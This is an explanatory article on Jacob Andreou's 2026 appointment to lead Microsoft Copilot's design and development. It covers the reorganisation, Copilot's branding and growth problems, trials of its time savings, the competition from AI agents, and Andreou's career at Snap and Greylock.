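# Jacob Andreou and the retooling of Microsoft Copilot

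## What is Copilot, and what was Jacob Andreou put in charge of?

Jacob Andreou leads the design and development of Copilot, Microsoft's artificial intelligence (AI) assistant. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, promoted him to executive vice president on 17 March 2026, as part of a reorganisation that combined the company's consumer and business Copilot work. Andreou had joined Microsoft about a year earlier from the venture capital firm Greylock, and before that had spent eight years at Snap, the maker of Snapchat. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to fix Microsoft’s Copilot*, a profile published in Fortune magazine on 27 June, reported that he oversaw more than 11,000 people (Herrera, 2026).

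Copilot is a family of products, and Nadella divided responsibility for it among five executives. Andreou's post is therefore narrower than "head of Copilot," which is what journalists often call him.

### One name, several products

The oldest Copilot is GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers. It works inside a code editor and suggests the next lines of code as the programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where developers store and share code, built it with OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and announced it in June 2021.

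The consumer chatbot came from a different part of the company. Microsoft launched it in February 2023 as Bing Chat, a feature of its search engine, and renamed it Copilot that November. It answers typed or spoken questions, much as ChatGPT does. It was free for personal use, and later got phone apps and a design separate from Bing's.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, announced in March 2023, is the paid assistant for work. It is built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and it can draw on a company's documents, email and meetings. That access is the main practical difference between it and consumer Copilot. If an employee asks what the team promised a supplier last Tuesday, Microsoft 365 Copilot can search the meeting transcript and the emails that followed, while consumer Copilot can't find out unless the employee pastes in the notes.

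So three products with separate origins and customers ended up under one name, and more followed. On an earnings call in January 2026, Nadella listed Dragon Copilot and Security Copilot beside the GitHub and Microsoft 365 versions, according to *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation*, an analysis by SAMexpert, a consultancy that advises companies on Microsoft licences. In January 2025 Microsoft had also given the name Microsoft 365 Copilot to its general app for opening Office files, so the name could mean either an app or a paid add-on. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were at one point more than a dozen Copilots and that customers found them confusing. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, conceded in an interview for Kahn (2026), *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, that sharing the name between home and work products had been confusing.

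In August 2026 Microsoft announced that it would merge the consumer Copilot app with the one for work. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* that the app unveiled on 25 September combines coding, always-on agents and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. "Copilot" on its own now usually means this shared assistant, which Andreou's organisation designs.

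### Models, tokens, agents and seats

All of these products depend on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. A model handles text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and writes its answer one token at a time. Every token it reads or writes takes some computing power, so the industry measures and charges for a model's work in tokens. The leading models inside Copilot come from other companies. OpenAI supplied them at first, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now supplies some too. Kahn explains that when a product uses an outside company's model, Microsoft has to pay that company for the tokens.

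A chatbot answers one question at a time, while an agent works towards a goal through many steps. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or editing a file. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the job is finished. Copilot Tasks, a consumer agent that Microsoft released as a limited preview in February 2026, is an early example. According to SAMexpert, the uses Microsoft suggested include checking apartment listings every week and scanning the inbox to pick out urgent messages and draft replies. An agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot does in a single exchange, because the model has to reread the state of the job at each step.

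Businesses have mostly bought Copilot by the seat, meaning one paid licence for one user. The standard price of Microsoft 365 Copilot has been $30 per user per month, regardless of how much each person uses it. Microsoft's income from a seat is therefore fixed, while its costs rise with use, and agents raise them fastest. For this reason, Microsoft has begun to add charges for usage on top of the licence.

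### Two chains of command

Until March 2026, consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot had different bosses. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, ran the consumer side. Microsoft (2024) announced that it had hired him to run a new organisation, Microsoft AI, which Nadella described as focused on "advancing Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research". Andreou worked at Microsoft AI as corporate vice president of product and growth. By the time of his promotion, he was leading the consumer Copilot effort, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

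Microsoft 365 Copilot sat in another division, Experiences + Devices, under Rajesh Jha, a veteran of more than 35 years at the company. In June 2025 Microsoft put Ryan Roslansky, then chief executive of its subsidiary LinkedIn, in day-to-day charge of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. GeekWire wrote at the time that Roslansky reported to Jha for that part of his job. Nadella was the only executive over both divisions.

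Jha named no single successor in the memos that made his retirement public on 12 March, Jha and Nadella's *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*. Instead, four of his lieutenants would report directly to Nadella: Roslansky, Perry Clarke, Charles Lamanna and Pavan Davuluri. Five days later, Nadella announced the Copilot reorganisation.

### What the March memos assign to Andreou

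The primary source for Andreou's job is *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, a pair of staff messages by Nadella and Suleyman that Microsoft published on its website. Nadella wrote that the company was bringing commercial and consumer Copilot together "as one unified effort" with four connected pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot experience | The assistant as people see and use it, at home and at work | Jacob Andreou |
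| Copilot platform | The shared systems on which the assistant runs | Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna, jointly |
| Microsoft 365 apps | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and related programs | Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna, jointly |
| AI models | Microsoft's own language models | Mustafa Suleyman |

Nadella named the pillars without defining them, but their leaders' other duties make it fairly clear what they cover. Roslansky ran Office. Clarke led the core infrastructure of Microsoft 365, which stores and moves customers' data. Lamanna came from business applications and agents. Nadella did not say how the three would split two pillars among themselves, a gap that SAMexpert also noticed. The executives had a few weeks to align their teams, and Jha wanted the organisation he was leaving to be settled by 1 July, the start of Microsoft's next financial year.

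Nadella listed four functions for Andreou's pillar: design, product, growth and engineering. Design covers how the assistant looks and behaves, and product covers which features to build or drop. Growth means winning users and bringing them back, which was Andreou's speciality at Snap. Engineering gives him the programmers who build the assistant, so he does not have to ask another division to carry out his designs.

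Andreou's control over Copilot is limited. To change how Copilot behaves inside Excel, he needs the people who run Excel. Faster or more accurate search through a company's files depends on the platform, and a cheaper in-house model has to come from Suleyman. Nadella reasoned that "org boundaries will simply reflect system architecture and product shape", meaning that each layer of the software should have its own management. As a result, most improvements a customer would notice require the managers of two or more layers to agree.

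Microsoft set up the Copilot Leadership Team, made up of Andreou, Roslansky, Lamanna, Clarke and Suleyman, to reach such agreements. Suleyman wrote that it would let them handle brand strategy, the product roadmap, models and core infrastructure together. Lamanna told Kahn that the aim was "one backend, one brain" for both consumers and workers. Kahn reported in May that Nadella, the chief executive, sits in on the team's weekly meetings and follows a running discussion of Copilot's development on Teams. His attendance means that disputes between pillars can be settled quickly, though by him rather than by Andreou.

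Andreou reports to Nadella, and the memos also give him a dotted line to Suleyman, who had been his manager at Microsoft AI until the March change. On an organisation chart, a solid line connects an employee to the manager who sets their goals and judges their results, while a dotted line connects them to a senior colleague whom they consult and keep informed. SAMexpert considers the arrangement ordinary corporate practice, meant only for coordination. Suleyman described a closer involvement, writing that he would take part in much of the daily running of Microsoft AI and support Andreou in "all areas of product strategy". Three months later, Herrera found that Andreou's organisation and Suleyman's laboratory were separate but cooperated closely, which suggests that Suleyman had not become a second manager to Andreou.

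### How far "in charge of Copilot" is accurate

Descriptions of the job vary, even within Fortune. The magazine wrote in March that Andreou would lead "the Copilot business", while two months later Kahn called him the executive responsible for Copilot's design. Kahn's description is closer to Nadella's memo, though it leaves out the engineers. The March description overstates his role, because Nadella's list of functions includes neither sales nor profit, and Althoff had already taken over many of Nadella's commercial duties in the autumn of 2025.

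The job Nadella described also doesn't cover some whole products. Neither he nor Suleyman mentioned GitHub Copilot or the Copilots for security and medicine in their messages. Davuluri, who took over Windows and devices from Jha, is not on the Copilot Leadership Team, although Windows is one of the main places where people encounter the assistant.

Andreou's role is hardest to separate from Lamanna's. Andreou is executive vice president, Copilot, and Lamanna is executive vice president, Copilot, Agents, and Platform. Microsoft's *Charles Lamanna* (2020), an author page since updated with this newer title, credits him with the "design, product development, and engineering" of Microsoft Copilot, as well as of Agent 365, its system for managing agents, and Copilot Studio, its tool for building them. Of the functions Nadella listed for Andreou, only growth is missing from Lamanna's page. Microsoft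 has therefore named different people in its two descriptions of who designs and builds Copilot, although a short biography is weaker evidence than a chief executive's memo, and whoever wrote it may have used "Microsoft Copilot" loosely for the business product.

The March division of responsibilities changed in the autumn, when Roslansky announced his departure. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, reported on 1 October that the heads of Office and Teams would answer to Lamanna and that Microsoft 365's chief designer would move to Andreou's team.

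### Suleyman's change of role

Andreou's promotion took the consumer products away from Suleyman, who kept the title of chief executive of Microsoft AI and continued to report to Nadella. Kahn wrote in Fortune that Nadella "stripped" Suleyman of the consumer products and put him in charge of developing models instead. Microsoft objected after publication, and Fortune added the company's response that Suleyman had lost nothing against his will and had actively helped restructure his team. GeekWire described the change more neutrally on the day of the announcement, writing that Microsoft was "narrowing" his role.

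Suleyman's account matches the company's. He wrote to staff that he and other leaders had worked for some time on a plan to unify Copilot, and that the new structure would let him put all his energy into superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human abilities. His task is to deliver models for Microsoft over the next five years, including ones that make its AI products cheaper to run. He later told The Verge that he had seen the change coming nine months earlier and called it "a long-held plan", according to telecomlive.in's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman on his ‘transfer’*.

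Earlier reporting supports part of this account. In November 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Suleyman was forming a team to build far more capable models. Until then, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from such work and capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman therefore had a large new project, which had been closed to him when he was hired, four months before he gave up the consumer products. But the new team shows only that his interest had moved to models. He kept the consumer products when he founded it, and the claim that he always meant to hand them over comes from him and Microsoft, who both had reason to prefer that story. The two accounts could also both be partly true, since Suleyman could have helped plan a reorganisation that Nadella would have ordered anyway.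 Consumer Copilot had by then stopped growing, with a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience, which gave Nadella a reason to want a change whatever Suleyman preferred.

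## Why did Microsoft think Copilot needed retooling?

Nadella wrote in the memo, which SAMexpert quotes, that the March reorganisation would help Microsoft "deliver more coherent and competitive experiences". Customers had been complaining for months that Copilot was neither coherent nor competitive. Kahn reports that Nadella had concluded by the autumn of 2025 that it was time for a reset. Most of the frank explanations came later. Judson Althoff, the head of the commercial business, listed Microsoft's mistakes in May 2026, but he was selling new versions of Copilot by then, which gave him some reason to criticise the old ones harshly.

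### One name, and a free version beside the paid one

Althoff, who holds a pilot's licence, joked to Kahn about the shared name: "The only thing worse than not having a copilot is having more than one." Businesses also had to distinguish the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot from Copilot Chat, a work chatbot that many Microsoft 365 customers received at no extra cost and that worked outside Word, Excel and the other Office programs.

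The similar names caused practical problems. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes a trial in a British ministry whose staff had both products. Some staff who read the security guidance could not tell which product it applied to. Many who were unsure of the rules became too cautious and used the paid assistant less. One admitted to being "more hesitant to use it than I should have been".

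Microsoft's sales policy added to the confusion. Althoff told Kahn that the company had rewarded sales staff for pushing the free version as well as the paid one, although only the paid one delivered what businesses wanted. "We got that wrong," he said. A customer who had tried only the free chatbot could easily think they had seen what Copilot could do. Althoff gave no figures, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many sales it lost through the policy. But uptake was low, with around 3% of business subscribers paying for Copilot, according to *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Law, 2026).

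Law blames part of the slow uptake on the split between the consumer and business teams. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems*, a Wall Street Journal story from February, cited similar complaints from current and former employees who had worked on the products. They said that users were frustrated by confusing branding and by programs that worked poorly together. Microsoft disputed the story's account of how Copilot was doing, and a spokesperson told TechFinitive, in *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*, that the company saw "strong, sustained momentum". Three months later Althoff conceded the point about branding.

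### A consumer chatbot that stopped growing

When Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024, part of his job was to find more users for the consumer chatbot. A year later it had about 20 million weekly users, roughly the same as when he arrived. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, showed executives that figure in March 2025, according to a report in the newsletter Newcomer cited in Engadget's *It seems like most Windows users don't care for Copilot*. By then ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and it later grew towards 900 million.

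In April 2025, Suleyman told Reuters for *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot* that his division tracked daily and weekly users, but that he pressed the team hardest on the rate of successful sessions. That is a reasonable way to improve a product, since people rarely return to a chatbot that fails them. But the rate can rise even if the chatbot gains no users, and Copilot's problem was the size of its audience.

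Bloomberg's *Microsoft Influencers Try to Make Copilot as Cool as ChatGPT* (2025) reported in November that Microsoft publicly claimed a much better-sounding figure of 150 million monthly users for its whole family of Copilots. That total included people who used Copilot at work and counted anyone who was active even once in a month. Google claimed 650 million monthly users for its Gemini assistant alone. By then, Microsoft was paying popular American influencers to promote the Copilot app to young people.

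The market research firm Sensor Tower, which uses the same measure for every company, counted about 6 million daily users of the Copilot app in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT, according to Law. Its count may miss people who used Copilot through Windows or Microsoft's Edge browser, but there would have to be very many of them to bring Copilot close to either rival. Copilot's share of paying chatbot subscribers also fell, from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, according to figures from the research firm Recon Analytics cited by SAMexpert.

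That January, Nadella told investors that Copilot's daily users had increased tenfold in a year and that the average user was having twice as many conversations. Both can be true of a product with few users. If he was counting business users, as his mention of a "daily habit" might suggest, his figures don't conflict with the consumer ones.

The underlying AI doesn't easily explain the consumer gap. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's models, and Engadget noted that they had similar features. ChatGPT had a head start and a famous name, and its users had little reason to switch to a similar product. Kahn writes that a large upgrade in 2025, which Microsoft intended to make Copilot more of a personal assistant, didn't restart growth.

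### Complaints about Excel and PowerPoint

Business customers had a more basic objection. In the summer of 2025, they were complaining to Microsoft about bugs in Copilot and about how poorly it handled Excel and PowerPoint tasks for them, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Charles Lamanna, the Office chief in the title, took the complaints to Nadella. He proposed paying Anthropic for its models, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post about the article. He evidently thought better design alone would not solve the problem.

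British civil servants had already shown the same pattern in a trial in late 2024. Monthly use of Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages, peaked at 71% of licence holders, but it never passed 23% in Excel or 24% in PowerPoint, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The trial was one of three large studies of what the paid assistant was worth.

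### Did the assistant save people time?

The Government Digital Service ran its trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024, with 20,000 staff at twelve public bodies. Near the end, 7,115 users estimated in a survey how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands ranging from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The service used the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Some 17% noticed no clear saving, while 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

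The 26-minute figure became a popular measure of Copilot's benefits, but it is based entirely on people's own estimates. The people who answered were also keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, while around a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long it would have taken without it. The analysts received 300 usable diaries, which described 1,424 uses. They counted the time as lost if someone had thrown away Copilot's output or had taken on a task only because Copilot was available, a correction that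 the wider survey lacked.

This made a large difference for some kinds of work. The average saving on drafting a document fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, but on data analysis it fell from 2 hours to 0.6. For presentations it fell from 0.8 hours to nothing, and scheduling took people more than half an hour longer per task with Copilot. In the cross-government survey, staff had said Copilot saved them 19 minutes on presentations and 9 on scheduling. The two studies covered the same product in the same months, so much of the gap between their results probably comes from the wasted effort that the survey left out.

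The department also watched eleven people at work, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know which people had used Copilot scored the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
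| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

Eleven people are far too few to draw firm conclusions from, and differences in skill could explain any of these gaps. Still, the Excel result contradicted the diaries. Staff believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but those who were observed using it took longer and made more mistakes. In PowerPoint, Copilot users finished sooner but produced much worse slides. Excel and PowerPoint were the two programs that customers complained about the following summer.

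In the diaries, 72% of staff still said they were satisfied with Copilot, and fewer than 1% said they were dissatisfied. But the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Productivity was not a main aim of the study and the department collected little data on it, so this is more a lack of evidence than a finding that productivity didn't improve.

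A randomised experiment gives a firmer answer, because chance decides who gets the tool. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, reports one with more than 6,000 workers at 56 large firms. When the product was new, firms could buy only a few licences, and these firms agreed to assign some by lottery. Microsoft's software then recorded how long the winners and losers spent on email, documents and meetings over about six months in 2023 and 2024. It did not record what they wrote, so the study could not measure whether their work got better or worse.

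Workers who won a licence spent 12 minutes less a week reading email, a reduction of about 7%. Fewer than 40% of them used Copilot in a typical week, however, so the researchers also estimated the effect on those who did. They assumed that an unused licence has no effect, so the whole saving must come from the users. Dividing 12 minutes by roughly 0.4 gives about half an hour a week, or 18% of the time those workers spent reading email. Users also finished Word documents 12% faster. Their time in meetings did not change, even though they used Copilot most in Teams.

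A later paper on the experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms and measures all the time they spent on email, including writing it. In the second half of the six months, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot spent two hours less on email each week. An earlier draft gave a saving of 3.6 hours, but for a smaller group of regular users. Copilot users also worked less outside normal hours. Beyond these changes, the researchers could not detect any difference in how much work people did or in the mix of their tasks.

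They suggest this is because anyone can change how they deal with their own inbox, but shorter meetings or a new division of labour require colleagues to agree, and few of those colleagues had Copilot. The experiment could not really test this explanation, because even in the teams with the most licences, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had one on average.

All three studies measured old versions of Copilot. The latest trial ended in December 2024, before Microsoft added Anthropic's models and before Copilot could carry out long tasks by itself. The studies therefore provide little information about the product Andreou took over, but they help explain what customers had experienced when they decided whether to buy more licences.

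At $30 a month, Copilot costs an employer about $3.50 for each hour saved if a worker saves two hours a week. That price looks reasonable on time alone, but the employer gains only if the worker uses the time well, and none of the studies could show that this happened. Buyers seem to have had the same doubt. According to SAMexpert, the research firm Forrester found in early 2026 that most organisations were still piloting Copilot, and that technology chiefs wanted to see specific results instead of "generic productivity claims".

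### From answering questions to finishing work

In 2025, while customers were evaluating Microsoft Copilot, Anthropic changed what they could expect from an AI assistant by releasing Claude Code, an agent that can write an entire program from a description. With the original GitHub Copilot, the programmer had remained in charge of the work. Kahn writes that Claude Code reshaped software development within six months. Cursor, a start-up, had already overtaken GitHub Copilot as the leading AI tool for programmers, and Claude Code then overtook Cursor.

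Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, brought the same approach to office work. Suppose a manager has to turn a month's sales figures into a presentation. With an older kind of assistant, she asks for a summary of the spreadsheet, checks it, asks for slides, and corrects them, so she still has to direct each step. She can instead give the whole job to an agent such as Cowork, which opens the files, works through the steps, and produces a presentation for her to check.

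This was awkward for Microsoft because Cowork could operate Excel and PowerPoint, so a customer could keep paying for Office but buy the AI that used it from another company. This also made Copilot's existing weaknesses more serious. An assistant that makes poor slides wastes a few minutes of its user's time, but people will not delegate a whole job to an agent unless they expect the result to be usable.

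Microsoft was working on its own agents by then. Its engineers were building Copilot Tasks the same month Cowork appeared, and Kahn describes them as behind in a race.

### What investors feared

Microsoft's share price reached a record in October 2025 and fell by about 34% between 28 October and 27 March 2026. The company lost $357 billion in market value in a single day. Andreou was promoted on 17 March.

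Kahn connects the fall with a wider sell-off in software shares, which traders called the "SaaSpocalypse" after software as a service (SaaS), or software rented by subscription. The sell-off eventually removed more than $2 trillion from the value of technology companies. Many investors had come to believe that businesses would not buy AI from their existing software suppliers. Some also wondered whether businesses would need to buy ready-made software at all once AI agents could write it to order. Both fears applied to Microsoft, which sells Office by subscription and was counting on Copilot to make each subscription worth more.

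Nobody can say how much of the 34% fall was due to Copilot. Other software companies fell too, including some that had made none of Microsoft's branding mistakes. Investors also had to consider Microsoft's capital expenditure on AI, which SAMexpert puts at $37.5 billion in one quarter. The slide continued even though AI revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, more than doubled over the year.

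Analysts were divided. Goldman Sachs still recommended the shares and argued that the market undervalued Microsoft's AI business in the long term. Karl Keirstead of UBS doubted that any company of Microsoft's size could move as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tal Liani of Bank of America thought it might not need to, and told Kahn that a Copilot that was merely good enough could succeed as part of a bundle with everything else Microsoft sells. If Liani is right, Copilot's poor work in Excel and PowerPoint was a more urgent problem than its lag behind the best agents, because customers were saying it was not yet good enough.

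### What a new product chief could fix

Andreou's new job best equipped him to fix the confusion between products. With both assistants under him, he could combine apps, drop duplicates and make Copilot behave the same way everywhere.

Andreou was also responsible for consumer growth, which was a harder problem. Better design might keep the people who tried Copilot, but most potential users already had a chatbot they were used to. He had already worked on consumer Copilot for about a year before his promotion, and it had remained far behind.

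Andreou had less control over the quality of Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint. Other executives ran those programs, and Lamanna's approach to Anthropic suggests that the choice of model mattered at least as much as the design around it. Althoff controlled sales incentives. Andreou also couldn't do anything about Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity, which limited how much AI the company could sell. Hood told investors in October 2025 that she had once expected supply to catch up with demand, but that this was not happening.

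The randomised experiment suggests an obstacle within customers' own workplaces. If Copilot saves time on email but doesn't change meetings or responsibilities, some of the missing benefit depends on managers reorganising the work, which Microsoft's designers can't do for them. Lamanna told Kahn that helping people change how they work had been the hardest part. He hoped an always-on agent would make it easier, since people could hand over a job without first redesigning it.

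## Who is Andreou, and how does he run the organisation?

Andreou made his career in consumer software, rising from designer to senior vice president at Snap. Colleagues at Microsoft admire his speed and grasp of technical detail. Critics say he has yet to prove himself in software for large companies, and some employees say the pace of work on Copilot is wearing them out.

### Education and first company

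Andreou grew up near Vancouver and took a degree in biomedical computing at Queen's University in Ontario. According to Herrera, he helped develop software and image-guided methods for removing tumours, and built apps at weekends for fun.

Queen's University (2013) confirms the subject of his degree and a prize he won as a student. In December of his third year, the university announced that he and Khalid Karim, a software engineering student at the University of British Columbia, had won Facebook's Global Hackathon Finals in California with a personalised shopping app they designed. In a hackathon, small teams build a working program in a day or two and then demonstrate it to judges.

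Karim told Herrera that the pair won nearly every hackathon they entered, largely because Andreou could turn a technical project into an engaging pitch. Once, a cloud failure wiped out their materials minutes before a demonstration, but Andreou presented the product from memory and they won. Karim is a long-standing friend who still lifts weights with Andreou at weekends, so this is a friendly account. But hackathons reward quick building and persuasive presentation, and colleagues at Microsoft praise Andreou for both.

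Before joining Snap, Andreou co-founded ThinkAkili, an analytics service for online retailers, according to *Jacob Andreou* (2023), the biography Greylock published when he became a partner there. He probably ran the company while studying, since he was a third-year student in late 2013 and would normally have graduated in 2015, the year he joined Snap.

### Eight years at Snap

Andreou joined Snap when it was just starting to make money. Its quarterly revenue grew from about $3.9 million when he joined to $1.3 billion in the last quarter of 2022, Mathews (2023) reported in the Fortune article *Snap growth executive Jacob Andreou joins Greylock as general partner*. Mathews says Andreou's first job there was product designer, while Greylock and Herrera say it was design engineer. He worked on Snapchat's first advertising formats and then helped set up its growth team.

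According to Herrera, Andreou became director of growth in 2017 and vice president of product in 2018. He spoke under the latter title in Android Authority's *The story behind Snapchat's Android rebuild* (2019), which supports the second date. As vice president, he oversaw product design, product management, data science and growth. Greylock says he ran a team of several hundred people for most of his time at Snap.

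By the summer of 2022 Andreou was senior vice president of product at Snap. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive, then made him senior vice president of growth, in charge of data science, growth operations and the products that earn money from Snapchat, according to a staff memo described in Axios' *Snap adds new execs amid ad market slowdown* (2022). Jack Brody took over the teams that designed the app. Snap had just warned investors that its revenue growth would slow, and its shares had fallen sharply. Andreou kept his rank and took on an urgent problem, but he lost control of most of Snapchat's design. Eight months later he announced that he was leaving.

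### How much of Snap's growth was his?

The figure most often cited about Andreou is the growth in Snapchat's daily users, from 80 million to 363 million. Greylock attributes the increase to a "Core-Product-Value growth framework" that he established and to his plan for expanding abroad. The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* shortened this to say that he spent eight years scaling the platform. But Greylock was promoting him as a new partner and gave no evidence that his framework caused the growth.

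Snap's engineers also have a strong claim to some of the credit. *Snapchat CEO* (Kamau, 2019) reported that in early 2019 Spiegel blamed a poor Android app for disappointing user growth, especially outside the United States. By then Snap was rewriting the app from scratch. Jerry Hunter, the head of engineering, told Android Authority that Gustavo Moura, a director of engineering, and a small group of colleagues had quietly built the framework for the new version. They wanted the app to run well on both cheap and expensive phones, and they left the layout almost unchanged. Andreou said that ideally people would notice only that everything was "way faster".

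If Spiegel was right about what had been holding Snapchat back, the engineers who fixed the Android app deserve much of the credit for its later growth abroad. Andreou, who ran the product teams in those years, deserves some too, but there is no good way to work out how much, because the growth depended on everything Snap did.

Individual products are easier to attribute. Greylock says he launched Spotlight, Snapchat's feed of short videos, and My AI, a chatbot that Snap built on OpenAI's technology. Spotlight appeared while he was head of product, but his role in My AI is less clear because it came out in early 2023, after Brody had taken over the product teams. If he did work on it, he had helped bring OpenAI's technology to a mass audience two years before he joined Microsoft to do much the same with consumer Copilot.

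### Greylock and the first year at Microsoft

Greylock made Andreou its ninth general partner in 2023, when he was 29. Mathews reported that only one other general partner was under 30. His record as an investor is too short to judge. Herrera writes that Andreou tried to invest in the AI companies Perplexity and Mercor but made no deal with either. Herrera names only one investment, the photo app Lapse, which Greylock also lists as Andreou's.

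In *From Ports to Transformations*, an essay about building products when technology is changing, Andreou advised founders to ask whether they had a new solution to a lasting need, and whether new technology had made that solution possible. He called a product that passes this test transformative, and contrasted it with a toy. By that standard, a chat window attached to a spreadsheet program is a weak product, while an agent that can finish the spreadsheet is promising.

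Microsoft recruited Andreou in 2025 to work under Suleyman, and he spent much of his first year on how consumer Copilot looked and felt. That October he presented Mico, an animated character that puts on glasses in "study" mode and changes colour and expression as a person talks to Copilot. He told the Associated Press that the aim was an "AI companion that you can really feel" (*Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed*, The Star, 2025). Users could easily switch Mico off, unlike Clippy, the paperclip that interrupted people in Microsoft Office.

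Business customers were complaining about Copilot's work in Excel that same year, a problem that Mico's friendlier face did not address. Five months after presenting Mico, Andreou was responsible for the business assistant too. In explaining the choice to staff, Nadella praised his "user-focused AI-first product making" and his part in Snap's growth, and Suleyman praised his product instincts, operational range and conviction. Neither cited growth in Copilot's users or income during his year on the consumer product.

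### The making of Copilot Tasks

Fortune attributes Nadella's confidence to Copilot Tasks, the consumer agent that Andreou had just finished. His team built it in about two months, and according to Herrera, the speed impressed Nadella.

Early in 2026, Andreou tested the agent by having it order a McDonald's cheeseburger, without help, to his apartment across from Microsoft's Silicon Valley campus. The burger was there by the time he got home. It was a sensible test because the agent had to get every step right, from choosing the item to giving the correct address.

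A single burger order doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, though. An agent that completes nine orders out of ten would probably pass one test, but most people would still find it too unreliable to use every day. Herrera doesn't report how many attempts the team made or how many failed.

The two months also ended in a preview rather than a finished product. The launch announcement, *Copilot Tasks*, invited people to join a waiting list, and the agent was still in public preview that summer. Microsoft's user instructions, *Using Copilot Tasks*, include ordering a pizza as an example and explain that Copilot asks for approval or hands back control before sensitive actions.

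According to Herrera, Andreou led a team that worked nonstop on Copilot Tasks, and employees said he had been hands-on with the developers. This account is more modest and more believable than The Next Web's statement that he "built" the product. Such involvement is still unusual for a corporate vice president, who normally manages other managers.

### What supporters and critics say

Employees told Herrera that Andreou had won respect because he understands the technology and immerses himself in projects. He helps build tools and often writes code on his days off. A few months before the profile, he arrived late for a workout with Karim because he had been getting OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to order his Uber. Colleagues also praised his confidence and his ability to inspire people. One former employee compared him to Bill Clinton for his skill at making everyone in a room feel included.

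Nadella probably values Andreou's technical side most, since he has started to work in a similar way himself. The marketing news site PPC Land, citing The Information, reported that Nadella posts detailed criticism of weak AI products in a Teams channel with about 100 of the company's top engineers. He also questions employees about their work in weekly meetings and gives them specific instructions. An executive who can discuss the code is more useful to him than one who has to consult others first.

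Some people who spoke to Herrera found Andreou overconfident, even when it was not clear that he was right. They also said he still had to prove himself in enterprise software. His experience with business customers was limited to advertisers at Snap and the retailers that ThinkAkili served. A large organisation may take months to approve new software and then expect it to work the same way for years, so a designer used to experimenting constantly with consumer apps has to learn to be more cautious.

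Mary Jo Foley, a journalist who has covered Microsoft for decades, raised further doubts in a GeekWire article soon after the profile appeared. She thought the plan to combine the consumer and business assistants made sense for someone from Snap, but expected it to be hard. Although the two Copilots shared a brand, she pointed out, they worked differently, used different data sources and had different architectures. Andreou could put both in one app, but making them work alike underneath also depended on the executives who run the platform.

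Foley's second argument was that Microsoft had already tried to bring a successful work product into people's homes, with a free version of Teams, and few people wanted it. This argument concerns demand more than engineering.

She also said outsiders often struggle at Microsoft compared with people who have spent years rising through the company. Suleyman, the previous outsider in charge, ran consumer Copilot for two years. Andreou had been at the company for only a year when Nadella promoted him, so he had little time to build the alliances his job depends on.

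Foley reported that Andreou was bringing in Peter Sellis, a former vice president at Snap and Discord, to lead design, growth and engineering for Copilot. Those are three of the four functions Nadella had assigned to Andreou, who presumably wanted a deputy he could trust with them. But Sellis also comes from consumer apps, so his arrival did not fill the gap in enterprise experience.

Foley ended by asking whether Andreou could bring order to more than two dozen products with Copilot in their names. Andreou gave an early answer in September, when he introduced the all-in-one app that Bishop described. Nadella had promised it for the summer, so it was at most a few days late.

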